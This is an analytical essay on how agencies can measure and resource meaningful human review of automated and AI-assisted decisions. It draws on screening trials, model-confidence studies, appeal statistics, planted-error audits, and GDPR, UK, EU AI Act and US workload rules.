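The MASAI researchers measured the results before anyone had to rely on them. They checked safety after about 80,000 women had been screened, when the AI group's detection rate was 6.1 per 1,000 against 5.1 in the other group, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*. The interval-cancer results came out in January 2026, nearly five years after the trial began. The same clinics double-read the other half of the scans throughout the trial, so they could have gone back to double reading for everyone if detection had fallen. The Australian government, by contrast, put Robodebt's savings in its budget before the first pilot.

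Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists could spend the time saved on more complex work with patients, rather than treating it as a reason to cut posts. Jessie Gommers, quoted by the American health-care journal AJMC, said this might shorten patients' waiting times.

Other agencies may find it harder to copy the method than the software. Pathology reports confirm which women have cancer, and cancer registries later identify many of the women screening missed. A benefit agency has no register of tenants who wrongly lost support, so it would have to produce its own evidence through audits or test cases.

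### Ranking cases by harm avoided per minute

MASAI allocated radiologists' time by the risk of cancer alone. A more general method also considers how much harm an error would do and how long it takes to find:

value of a review minute = p × d × h ÷ m

Here p is the chance that the proposal is wrong, d is the chance that a full review catches the error, h is the harm the error would do, and m is the number of minutes the review takes. The agency ranks its cases by this value and reviews them in order until it runs out of time, but it reserves some time to check a random sample of the rest.

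Suppose the housing agency still has its eight reviewers, who together work 56 hours a day on 480 proposals. Of these, 360 are simple cases that take 8 minutes each to review, and one in 60 is wrong. The other 120 involve several employers and take 24 minutes each, and one in five is wrong. The average review still takes 12 minutes. A full review catches 80 per cent of errors, and every error does the same harm.

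Reviewers catch an average of 0.1 errors per hour on simple cases and 0.4 per hour on complicated ones, so the complicated cases come first, even though each takes three times as long. Reviewing all the complicated cases takes 48 hours, which leaves eight hours for a random sample of 60 simple cases.

| | Cases chosen at random | Complicated cases first |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated cases reviewed | 70 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
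| Simple cases reviewed | 210 of 360 | 60 of 360 |
| Errors caught | 14 | 20 |
| Errors missed | 16 | 10 |

The same staff catch six more errors a day. To catch 20 errors by choosing cases at random, the agency would need 80 hours of review a day, or between 11 and 12 reviewers.

Tenants with simple cases do worse, because missed errors in those cases rise from about three a day to about five. Also, 300 proposals take effect without any human check, which the law may not allow. In MASAI, by contrast, at least one radiologist read every scan. The ranking would reverse if an error in a simple case did more than four times as much harm as one in a complicated case, for example because those tenants were close to eviction.

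The agency uses the random sample to check whether simple cases are still safe to skip, although an hour spent on it catches a quarter as many errors. If a database fault raised the error rate in simple cases from one in 60 to one in six, reviewers would catch eight errors a day in the sample instead of about one.

### Teaching software when to ask

The agency in this example knows how often each type of proposal is wrong. In practice, somebody has to estimate the risk for each case. Computer scientists study this problem as "learning to defer", in which software either decides a case or passes it to a person.

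*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) treats the burden of passing a case to an expert as dependent on how busy the experts are, whereas simpler versions treat it as constant. Its software learns from experts' answers, but it gets them only for the cases it passes on. Software that is wrongly confident about a type of case could therefore keep deciding those cases alone and never receive the answers that would correct it, which is another reason to send experts a random sample of cases.

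Other researchers do not assume that all reviewers are alike. *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026) describes a system that learns over time which agents are good at which tasks and keeps each agent within a long-run limit, such as one set by workload or staffing. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person's accuracy as changing with the amount of work they have already done, and sets a minimum and maximum workload for each person.

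Chatrath and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Scale AI, measured how much human review different AI systems need. They gave 16 systems 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system answered and stated its confidence as a percentage. Answers below a chosen confidence level would go to a clinician. The researchers chose that level for each system on half of the questions and tested it on the other half, using this formula:

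reliability = c × a + (1 − c) × r

Here c is the share of answers accepted without review, a is the accuracy of those answers and r is the accuracy of the reviewers.

On the first half of the questions, GPT-5.4 answered 72.8 per cent correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5 per cent. Yet humans had to review 39.2 per cent of GPT-5.4's answers, and only 29.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's, to show with 95 per cent confidence that reliability was at least 76 per cent. Sonnet 5's confidence in its answers was a better guide to whether they were right. By the formula, about 84 per cent of its accepted answers were correct, compared with 78 per cent of GPT-5.4's.

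An agency that chose between these two systems on accuracy alone could therefore have a third more review work. The exact gap is less certain, because many systems use only a few confidence levels, so their review rates move in large steps. For example, Qwen-3.7-Plus was as accurate as MiniMax-M3 and its confidence was a better guide to whether its answers were correct, but 62 per cent of its answers needed review, compared with 34 per cent of MiniMax-M3's.

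Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would be right 90 per cent of the time; no clinician reviewed any answers in the study. If reviewers were right only 80 per cent of the time, people would have to review 41.6 per cent of Sonnet 5's answers and 68.8 per cent of GPT-5.4's to meet the target, and nine of the 16 systems could meet it only if people reviewed every answer. So when reviewers are too rushed to be accurate, more cases need review.

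### Where the method fails

Ranking cases by the software's confidence protects people only if that confidence is lower when the software is wrong. In the study by Chatrath and colleagues, some of the Gemini models output 100 per cent confidence on up to 73 per cent of cases, so an agency could not use confidence to rank those cases. Ranking could also miss the cleaner's case, which would probably count as simple because it involved one employer and a clear mismatch between two figures. Its chance of a full review would then fall from 58 per cent to one in six. An automatic check for doubled wages would help only after someone had discovered that fault.

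Harder cases also need more time each. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. If they stopped reading the scans tagged as normal, they would read 59 per cent fewer scans in the AI group but save only about 46 per cent of their reading time, and their average time per scan would rise by a third.

At the housing agency, reviewers who concentrate on complicated cases would each complete about 22 cases a day instead of 60, and a dashboard would show their productivity falling by nearly two-thirds. If the planning system still allowed seven minutes per case, it would calculate that 180 cases a day needed three reviewers, when they would actually need eight.

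Parikh and Lexa (2026), in *Radiologist burnout*, describe a similar problem in the United States, where many radiologists' pay depends on a measure of output that does not account for the complexity of each case. A radiologist whose easy scans go to software could earn less for harder work. They add that normal scans help radiologists remember what healthy anatomy looks like, and that a whole day of complex cases may be stressful. They also cite a review of 48 studies of AI in medical imaging. Most of the studies that measured time reported savings, but when the reviewers pooled comparable studies, they found no evidence that AI reduced overall time on imaging tasks.

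A finance office can also cancel this benefit by cutting staff. Once the housing agency's reviewers catch 0.4 errors an hour on complicated cases, five of them can catch 14 errors a day, as many as eight did when they chose cases at random. The agency could then cut three posts and truthfully report that its reviewers caught as many errors as before. But tenants would again suffer 16 missed errors a day instead of 10, and nobody would have time to check the random sample.

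## Measuring whether review is real

The housing agency could truthfully report that five reviewers caught as many errors as eight had, because it counted only the errors they caught. An auditor also needs to estimate how many errors the reviewers miss to tell whether their review is substantive or nominal. The agency has no such estimate (at Cigna, nobody would tell the doctors how often appeals overturned their decisions). But its software records how often reviewers override a proposal and how long they keep each file open.

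### Two explanations for a 2 per cent override rate

Suppose reviewers override 2 per cent of proposals. If all of those overrides are correct, the override rate equals p × d, the share of proposals that are wrong multiplied by the share of wrong proposals that reviewers catch. Very different offices can arrive at the same 2 per cent:

| Proposals that are wrong | Errors that reviewers catch | Override rate | Errors missed per 10,000 proposals |
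|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 80% | 2% | 50 |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 300 |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 1,800 |

An office with a good tool and careful reviewers can have the same override rate as one with a poor tool where hardly anyone checks its decisions. A falling override rate is just as ambiguous, since either the software has improved or the reviewers have stopped checking.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a conceptual paper about automated software security, recommends comparing reviewers' override rate with the tool's measured error rate. It argues that someone who never overrides a tool known to make mistakes is not reviewing. That is right over thousands of cases, but a reviewer who sees only 50 cases from a tool that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has a 60 per cent chance of meeting no errors.

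A high override rate doesn't prove much either. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British family doctors who use AI to write up consultations, 41 per cent said they corrected nearly all the notes, but about half considered the errors minor or insignificant. If managers set a minimum override rate, reviewers could meet it by changing a few words or overruling some proposals at random. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) therefore advises auditors to read some cases as well as count corrections. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests that reviewers record their reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and that someone audit a sample of the agreements. Under a tight quota, though, reviewers may paste the same reason into every file.

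### What time logs can rule out

*Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), gives the example of a person who has to check 100 reports of 100 pages each in a day. The AEPD calculates that this person would have to read 21 pages a minute. Time logs can therefore reveal when substantive review was impossible, but a log with enough time on it doesn't prove that the review took place.

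Reviewers with the same average review time can work very differently. Suppose two reviewers at the housing agency each close 60 cases a day at an average of seven minutes. One spends between five and nine minutes on every file. The other accepts 45 proposals after a minute each and spends 25 minutes on each of the remaining 15. An auditor should look at the whole distribution of review times, especially the share of proposals that reviewers accepted faster than anyone could open and read the documents. The second reviewer may still be the better one if the 15 cases were the risky ones. To find out, the auditor would have to compare the times with the length and difficulty of the files.

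Reviewers can defeat a time log by leaving a file open while they do something else. An employer might respond by tracking typing and mouse movements, but these are poor evidence of checking. When Dissanayake and colleagues watched people use a coding agent, keystroke counts and cursor distance did not distinguish those who fixed a hidden mistake from those who missed it. People who fixed it spent 62 per cent of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it, so an activity tracker would have rated the more careful people as idle. Eye movements were not a reliable guide either, and heart and breathing measurements did not differ between the two groups.

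Reviewers who work faster and feel more confident are not necessarily reviewing better. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display helped people find an AI agent's errors more quickly and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Why appeals count too few errors

Appeals provide evidence from outside the review team. The inspector general of the US health department found that 19 Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 per cent of requests for nursing-home care in June 2024 (HHS OIG, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, 2026). Patients or their doctors appealed against 18 per cent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of the denials that were appealed.

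Patients appealed against 18 of every 100 denials and won about 17 of those appeals. Nobody tested the other 82 denials, so if every reversal corrected a mistake, anywhere from 17 to 99 per cent of all denials could have been wrong.

Applying the 95 per cent to all denials probably overstates the problem, because people with strong cases have more reason to appeal. But some people with strong cases never appeal, perhaps because they don't know the procedure or fear that complaining will count against them, so counting only the 17 reversals understates the problem.

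A broader comparison suggests that both effects are real. Across all types of care in 2024, patients appealed against 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage denials and won 80.7 per cent of those appeals, according to AHA's *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*. Appeals therefore reversed about 9 per cent of all denials. In an earlier study, the inspector general had experts recheck a random sample of denials from June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. HHS OIG's *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* reports that 13 per cent of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Because the years differ, the gap between 9 and 13 per cent does not measure the errors that appeals missed, but the 13 per cent error rate in the random sample is far below the 80.7 per cent reversal rate among appealed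 denials.

An insurer may reverse a denial for reasons other than error. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) points out that if an insurer upholds its denial, the case goes to an independent reviewer, and losing there hurts the insurer's quality rating. Reversing the denial early may therefore be safer for the insurer. The first request may also have lacked a document that the patient supplied later.

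An organisation can reduce the number of reversals by making it harder to appeal, and percentages alone would not reveal this. US insurers now have to publish the share of appealed denials they reverse, but KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) notes that they don't have to publish the number of appeals. A reported rate of zero could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed.

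The inspector general's 2026 report also covers naviHealth, the company that judged case managers by an algorithm's predictions. NaviHealth processed half of the nursing-home requests and denied 14 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent at insurers that processed requests themselves. When patients appealed, insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's denials. This reversal rate is a good reason to investigate the company's first reviews, but it doesn't show whether the reversed denials resulted from haste, poor training, missing records or an algorithm.

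### Checking a random sample again

An organisation can check the cases that nobody appeals by having other reviewers decide a random sample of them again. In a blind second review, these reviewers don't see the software's proposal or the first reviewer's decision, because either could sway their own.

This is slow work. Rechecking 300 accepted proposals at twelve minutes each would take the housing agency 60 hours, slightly more than a full day's work for all eight reviewers. If they found 11 errors, the estimated error rate among accepted proposals would be 3.7 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 6 per cent. The true rate would probably be higher, because second reviewers miss errors too.

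But rechecking can also reveal why decisions were wrong. The inspector general's 2019 sample included 250 refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and 18 per cent of these were wrong. Most of the mistakes happened because staff overlooked something, such as a document, or because systems were badly programmed.

Rechecking is less useful when an agency defines the errors itself and its reputation depends on the result. The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides appeals from veterans who have been refused benefits. In 1998 it began having experienced attorneys check a random sample of judges' draft decisions, about one in twenty, and tell the judges about legal errors before the decisions went out. Because the sample was random, researchers could compare checked decisions with unchecked ones.

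*Quality review of mass adjudication* made this comparison using data on nearly 600,000 cases. The checks had no noticeable effect on how often veterans appealed further or how often the higher court sent cases back, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, a summary by SIEPR, the Stanford institute where the lead researcher works. Yet the Board told Congress for over a decade that 91 to 95 per cent of its decisions were accurate. When veterans appealed decisions in which the Board's attorneys had found no error, the court still sent the case back nearly three-quarters of the time.

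The researchers concluded that the Board used a very lenient definition of error, which helped it report good results while trying to keep output high. David Ames, who once ran the review office and co-wrote the study, said its attorneys were producing "an essentially arbitrary number".

The three-quarters figure covers only cases that veterans chose to appeal, so it is not the Board's error rate. The court also often sends a case back because the Board explained its decision poorly, and the outcome may not change. But GAO's *VA Disability Benefits* (2023) reports that the Board had no written procedure for calculating its accuracy figure and had lost some of the data, so GAO could not verify the figure for two of the four years it examined. GAO also recommended that the Board study whether its judges decide similar cases consistently, but the Board refused, citing the judges' independence.

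Radiologists have similar difficulties when they score one another. In RADPEER, the American College of Radiology's programme, a radiologist looks at a scan that a colleague has already read and scores how far they agree. The second radiologist knows the first reading and may have to mark down someone they work with. Radiology Business reports that radiologists record too few disagreements, partly because they fear retribution or don't want to spend time documenting them.

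The scores also provide little information about individuals. If one radiologist misses something significant in 1 per cent of scans and another in 2 per cent, a hospital would need to recheck about 2,300 scans by each to have an 80 per cent chance of telling them apart. This would take nearly three years at three to four rechecked scans a day, the average that Diagnostic Imaging reports.

Many radiologists doubt that peer review helps. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Peer Learning Guide 2025* (2026) cites a survey in which only 19.8 per cent said peer review had changed how they practised. At one academic institution, 58 per cent said they did it only to meet requirements. Many American practices have therefore adopted "peer learning", in which radiologists volunteer instructive cases for anonymous discussion, as RSNA's *Peer Learning Across the Globe* describes. This may teach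 them more, but practices can't calculate an error rate from volunteered cases.

### Planting known errors

An auditor can directly measure how often reviewers catch errors by planting cases with known mistakes. The housing agency could copy 60 old files, change the names, insert one mistake in each and mix them into the reviewers' normal work over several weeks. The software would block any letters from these cases, so no real tenant could lose support.

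Suppose reviewers catch 21 of the 60. Their detection rate is 35 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 24 to 48 per cent. The number of errors they miss also depends on how often the tool is wrong. If 5 per cent of proposals are wrong, 10,000 proposals contain 500 errors and reviewers miss about 325, or roughly 260 to 380 given the interval for the detection rate. If only 2 per cent are wrong, they miss about 130.

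The auditor can also combine the test with the override rate. Since the override rate is p × d, dividing it by the detection rate d gives an estimate of p. The table compares two offices that both override 2 per cent of proposals:

| Planted errors caught | Estimated share of proposals that are wrong | Errors missed per 10,000 proposals | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 of 60 | 2.1% | 11 | 3 to 32 |
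| 21 of 60 | 5.7% | 370 | 220 to 630 |

Sixty planted errors can reveal differences between these offices that the override rate could not. The calculation assumes that every override is correct and that the planted errors are as hard to find as real ones. If real errors are harder to find, reviewers miss more of them than the table suggests.

### Planted threats at airports

Airports have used planted errors for decades. Threat-image projection adds X-ray images of bombs, guns and knives to the images of passengers' bags and records whether the screener reports them. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. The system planted a threat in 2.9 per cent of bags and told screeners immediately whether they had found one.

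The airport also sent people through security with real prohibited items. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items in these covert tests, and those who had detected more planted images tended to find more of them. But the planted images were easier to find than the smuggled items, so a screener who catches 90 per cent of planted images will probably catch a smaller share of real threats.

Scoring individual reviewers reliably takes many tests. Buser and colleagues measured reliability, the share of the variation in screeners' scores that reflects real differences in ability. About 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Experts recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, if a score has consequences for the person. Reaching 0.9 took 357 images in the first six months and would have taken 728 in the last six, more than any screener saw.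 The housing agency could therefore use its 60 planted files to measure its team's performance, but not to identify its worst reviewer.

The number needed grew because average scores rose towards the maximum, which left fewer differences to measure. Screeners may have improved at their jobs or learned to recognise the images. Screeners at one airport thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the images, especially the easy ones, when average scores approach 90 per cent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test cases secret and changing them regularly, because an adversary who learned them could optimise against them.

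The airport's system also did not measure false alarms, so a screener could have scored 100 per cent by reporting every bag. An agency can avoid this problem by also planting files with correct proposals and counting how often reviewers wrongly override them.

### Choosing which errors to plant

The score depends largely on which errors are planted. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 8 per cent of the planted coding mistakes on one task and 75 per cent on another. A manager who wanted a good result could plant only obvious mistakes. It is safer to have an outside auditor choose errors that second reviews have found in real files, and to report the results for each type separately.

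Some of the planted files should have something missing. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in health care, cites evidence that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, but warns that omissions may be especially hard to notice because nothing on the page is wrong.

Some of the planted proposals should also be too harsh and others too lenient. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from a person or an AI. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, reports that the experts were more likely to accept a wrongly harsh score if they thought it came from an AI. A benefit agency that tested its reviewers only with overpayments could miss the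 same weakness.

An agency could plant errors to check whether a staff cut is safe, but a small test may give false reassurance. Suppose the housing agency's reviewers catch 30 of 60 planted errors before a cut and 21 of 60 afterwards. Detection has dropped by 15 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from a rise of about 2 points to a fall of about 32, so a manager could say that the test found no statistically significant harm. To have an 80 per cent chance of confirming a drop of that size, the agency would need to plant about 170 errors before the cut and another 170 after it. At twelve minutes per file, each round would take 34 hours of review time, which is harder to spare with fewer staff.

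## Legal duties and workload limits

An agency that measures how many errors its reviewers miss can still give them too little time, unless it is required to act on the result. Many European and American laws require a person to take part in certain decisions, but few specify how much time that person must have. US cervical screening is an exception, because a federal rule limits how many slides one person may read in a day.

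### When a person's involvement counts

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the loss of a tenant's housing support. An organisation can automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises it and provides safeguards.

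Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under guidelines that EU data protection authorities revised in 2018, as quoted by the AEPD, an organisation cannot avoid the article by "fabricating human involvement", such as by having somebody click "accept" at the end. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. The guidelines set no minimum review time, but a reviewer who never opens the cleaner's payslip has not considered all the relevant data.

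The AEPD's own advice is more explicit about workload, listing the time needed for each decision among the things a reviewer must have. The advice also covers whether an organisation limits how many decisions reviewers may dispute, or harms reviewers who dispute them. A target like naviHealth's, which penalised case managers for straying from the algorithm's prediction, would count against an organisation.

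In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as Rijo (2026) summarises the case in *Explaining automated decision-making*. A lender had refused a German woman a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA said that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The court noted that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases", according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

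The ruling makes it harder to rely on a reviewer's formal power to disagree. But it doesn't establish how thoroughly the lender would have to examine an application for the decision to count as its own.

### Uber's reviewers

Drivers took Uber to court in the Netherlands for deactivating their accounts over alleged fraud. Uber claimed that a risk team in Kraków manually investigated each case, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this defence and found that the reviews were only symbolic, as Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* reports. Uber lost this point because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. An organisation that keeps no record of what its reviewers read, or of how often they change a decision, could lose on the same point.

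In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, mainly for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts between 2018 and 2022. Complaints from 171 French drivers led to the investigation, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. Uber has appealed. A spokesperson told Reuters that Uber's policies include human reviews (Sterling, in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

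The size of the fine gives companies a strong reason to employ reviewers, but not necessarily to give them enough time. According to the French regulator CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the authority based its decision on a "complete absence of human intervention". It therefore did not have to decide how much review would have been enough.

### "A manageable caseload" in Britain

The UK replaced its version of Article 22 in February 2026. Organisations there may now automate significant decisions if they provide safeguards, which include telling people about the decision, letting them contest it and providing human intervention. Tighter restrictions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The new law treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement".

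The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, explains that phrase in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). A reviewer should assess the proposed decision before it takes effect, understand the system's limits, consider the relevant data and be free to change the outcome. Every decision needs this review, so spot checks are not enough.

On that reading, the housing agency's plan to concentrate on complicated cases would leave 300 decisions a day solely automated. A British agency could do this if it provided the safeguards. An agency in the EU would probably need a law authorising it. In both places, people who don't know they can contest a decision would benefit little from human review.

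In a recruitment case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software rates candidates red, amber or green. The hiring manager's training says to review every score, but the manager concentrates on green candidates and only glances at red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as solely automated, even though a person submitted them. The same manager can therefore give some applicants a substantive review and others only a nominal one.

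The ICO comes closest to a workload rule in its audit toolkit. The ICO's *Human review* advises organisations to give reviewers "a manageable caseload" and enough resources to spend appropriate time on their tasks. It also suggests logging overrides and the reasons for them, and planning how to return to manual work if the software fails. An organisation that has already cut its reviewers may no longer have the staff to carry out such a plan.

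The toolkit lists manageable caseloads as a way to meet the regulator's expectations but does not specify a number. The ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026) states that the guidance on automated decisions will inform a statutory code of practice. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

The EDPS likewise advises organisations to provide "appropriate and sufficient time for review" but doesn't specify how much time that is. It notes that its paper is not a legal interpretation. It also wants outside auditors to check whether reviewers have enough time to intervene. Such audits would be more useful than a general promise of sufficient time, because an auditor can compare staffing with caseload and test whether reviewers find errors.

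### What the EU's AI Act leaves open

Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and override it or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

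Neither article mentions minutes, caseloads or staffing levels. A court might decide that "support" includes enough time, but Article 26 also leaves organisations free to organise their own resources. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a camera to a database. In most cases, two qualified people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. EU lawmakers were therefore willing to specify the number of reviewers for one type of decision, but they did not specify how long a review should take.

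Developers could fill part of this gap. They have to describe the necessary oversight measures in their instructions, and organisations that use the software have to follow those instructions. If a developer had tested the housing agency's software with reviewers who had twelve minutes per file, it could make twelve minutes a condition of use. But a company that sells software by promising to save labour has little reason to set such a condition.

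These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as benefits and credit, and from August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment in July 2026 postponed the first date to 2 December 2027 and the second to 2 August 2028. Until the duties apply, tenants whose support an algorithm proposes to stop will have to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

### Doctors who must decide for themselves

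Several American states have laws on who may refuse to pay for medical care. Since 2025, California has required a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional to make any denial based on medical necessity, after considering the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. Arizona requires a medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement. Texas prohibits companies that review requests from using an automated system to make any part of a denial decision.

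Such laws make it difficult to defend a doctor who signs fifty denials at once. The PXDX lawsuits concern older duties of this kind. The laws also focus doctors' time on denials, the decisions most likely to hurt patients, because insurers can usually still approve requests automatically. But state insurance laws generally don't cover Medicare Advantage plans or employers that pay for their staff's care themselves.

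These laws don't set a minimum time for the doctor's review. California does limit how long the insurer can take to decide, usually to five business days for a routine request and 72 hours for an urgent one. A missed deadline leaves a record, but a regulator would have to examine time logs and files to find out whether a doctor read the patient's history.

### A legal limit of 100 slides a day

In a smear test, a doctor or nurse takes cells from a woman's cervix, and a laboratory worker called a cytotechnologist looks for abnormal ones under a microscope. A slide can contain tens of thousands of cells, and only a few may be abnormal. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that American laboratories were missing cancers. Some laboratories paid staff by the slide and let them read far more slides than experts considered safe.

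Congress responded in 1988 with a law that required the health department to cap the number of slides one person may read per day. The resulting federal rule allows no more than 100 in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours, which averages 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who reads slides for only four hours may read 50, and working at a second laboratory does not raise the limit.

The rule also requires each laboratory to set a personal limit for every cytotechnologist, which may be well below 100 slides. A supervisor bases the limit on how accurately that person reads slides and reassesses it at least every six months. A qualified person must also recheck at least 10 per cent of the slides that cytotechnologists consider normal. The results help set each person's limit and can reveal missed abnormalities that a count of completed slides would not show.

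It is hard to know how many cancers the cap itself has prevented, because the government introduced it along with other measures, including rechecks and tests of individual staff.

### Counting slides that software has searched

The cap became harder to apply when laboratories began using software to search slides. One system selects 22 small areas for the cytotechnologist to examine. The cytotechnologist can report the slide as normal without looking at the rest if nothing in those areas looks suspicious, but otherwise has to examine the whole slide.

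The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved this system for up to 200 slides a day, but laboratories disagreed about how to count the slides that staff examined twice. If they counted such a slide only once, cytotechnologists could exceed the intended workload while their records showed that they had obeyed the law. In 2010 the FDA clarified the method. A look at only the selected areas counts as half a slide, a full examination counts as one, and a slide that needs both counts as one and a half. If f is the share of slides that need a full examination after the first look, the limit is:

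maximum slides per day = 100 ÷ (0.5 + f)

| Share that need a full examination | Maximum slides in eight hours | Average time per slide |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 2.4 minutes |
| 15% | 153 | 3.1 minutes |
| 30% | 125 | 3.8 minutes |
| All | 66 | 7.3 minutes |

If a laboratory counted a slide examined twice as one slide, a cytotechnologist who fully examined 15 per cent of slides could read 173 slides, instead of 153 under the FDA's method. The FDA's method is better because it counts the extra work that a suspicious slide creates.

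A laboratory can comply with the cap and still set a quota that rules out full examination of most slides. If it expects 180 slides a day from each person, staff can fully examine only about 5.6 per cent before they reach the legal limit. Like the override ceiling at a benefits office, that percentage does not depend on how many slides are abnormal.

Professional bodies wanted lower workloads. In 2010 the pathologist Tarik Elsheikh and colleagues found that cytotechnologists who used the software became significantly less accurate when they read more than 100 slides a day. A task force of the American Society of Cytopathology later recommended that a laboratory's staff average no more than 70 slides a day and screen for at most seven hours. It also recommended fully examining at least 15 per cent of the slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal results. This minimum matters because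 a cytotechnologist can save time by treating doubtful cells as normal.

### Banning quotas for pharmacists

Since 2022, California has prohibited large pharmacy chains from setting quotas for work that requires a pharmacist's or technician's licence, such as filling prescriptions. A chain may still evaluate the quality of its staff's work, but it may not judge them against a fixed number of tasks.

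Banning a quota, which sets a minimum workload, has a different effect from imposing a cap, which sets a maximum. If 400 prescriptions arrive while one pharmacist is on duty, a ban protects the pharmacist from punishment for filling only 300, but it does not provide anyone to fill the other 100 while customers wait. A cap of 300 would force the chain to add staff, send customers elsewhere or make them wait.

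A ban is therefore most useful where an employer has enough staff but rewards them for speed.

### Arguments against caps

The most obvious objection to caps is that they lengthen queues. If the housing agency limited each reviewer to 35 cases a day, or twelve minutes per case, its eight reviewers could complete 280 of the 480 daily proposals. The other 200 would wait, and the backlog would reach 4,000 after twenty working days. To keep up, the agency would need to have fourteen reviewers or reduce the number of proposals.

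Who that backlog harms depends on what happens while a case waits for review. If the agency keeps paying tenants until someone reviews their files, the delay costs the agency money and gives it a reason to hire more reviewers. If new applicants get nothing while they wait, a strict cap could harm them more than a hurried review would. Lawmakers could reduce this harm by letting agencies approve straightforward applications automatically and applying the cap only to refusals.

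Managers may also treat the maximum as a target for everyone. The federal slide rule forbids laboratories from using 100 slides as a performance target, and the personal limits give slower staff some protection. A cap without these provisions could make matters worse by leading managers to expect 35 cases a day from a reviewer who works carefully at 25.

It is also hard to decide what the limit should be. The radiologists who oppose mandatory limits are right that no single reading speed suits every person and every image. Cervical screening partly addresses this problem by combining a general maximum with limits based on each person's measured accuracy. The general maximum of 100 slides is still partly arbitrary, and the evidence on software-assisted screening suggests that it is too high for some staff. But a maximum is worth setting even without an exact safe number, because laboratories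 without a maximum had let staff read too many slides.

A simple count also ignores differences between cases. Under a cap of 35, a reviewer could receive 35 complicated cases that need 24 minutes each, a total of 14 hours of work. The agency could copy the FDA and weight its cases. If a twelve-minute case counted as one, a complicated case would count as two and a simple eight-minute case as two-thirds. A reviewer who handled only complicated cases would then have a limit of 17 a day.

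### Should agencies have to prove that oversight works?

Ben Green thinks better rules for reviewers would still leave a more basic problem. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policy documents from around the world: 23 proposed or enacted laws, eight pieces of government guidance, and ten documents about two controversial types of risk-assessment tool in the US. Few of these policies cited evidence that people could do what the policies required of them. Those that discussed such evidence usually mentioned reservations, such as people's tendency to rely too heavily on an algorithm's advice.

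Green concludes that people cannot reliably perform the oversight that these policies expect. Worse, a requirement for human review can make a flawed tool seem acceptable. An agency that might have rejected the tool adopts it because a person will check the results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the software company can blame that person. This resembles Clyde's argument about accountability, but Green also blames the lawmakers who treat a reviewer as a sufficient safeguard.

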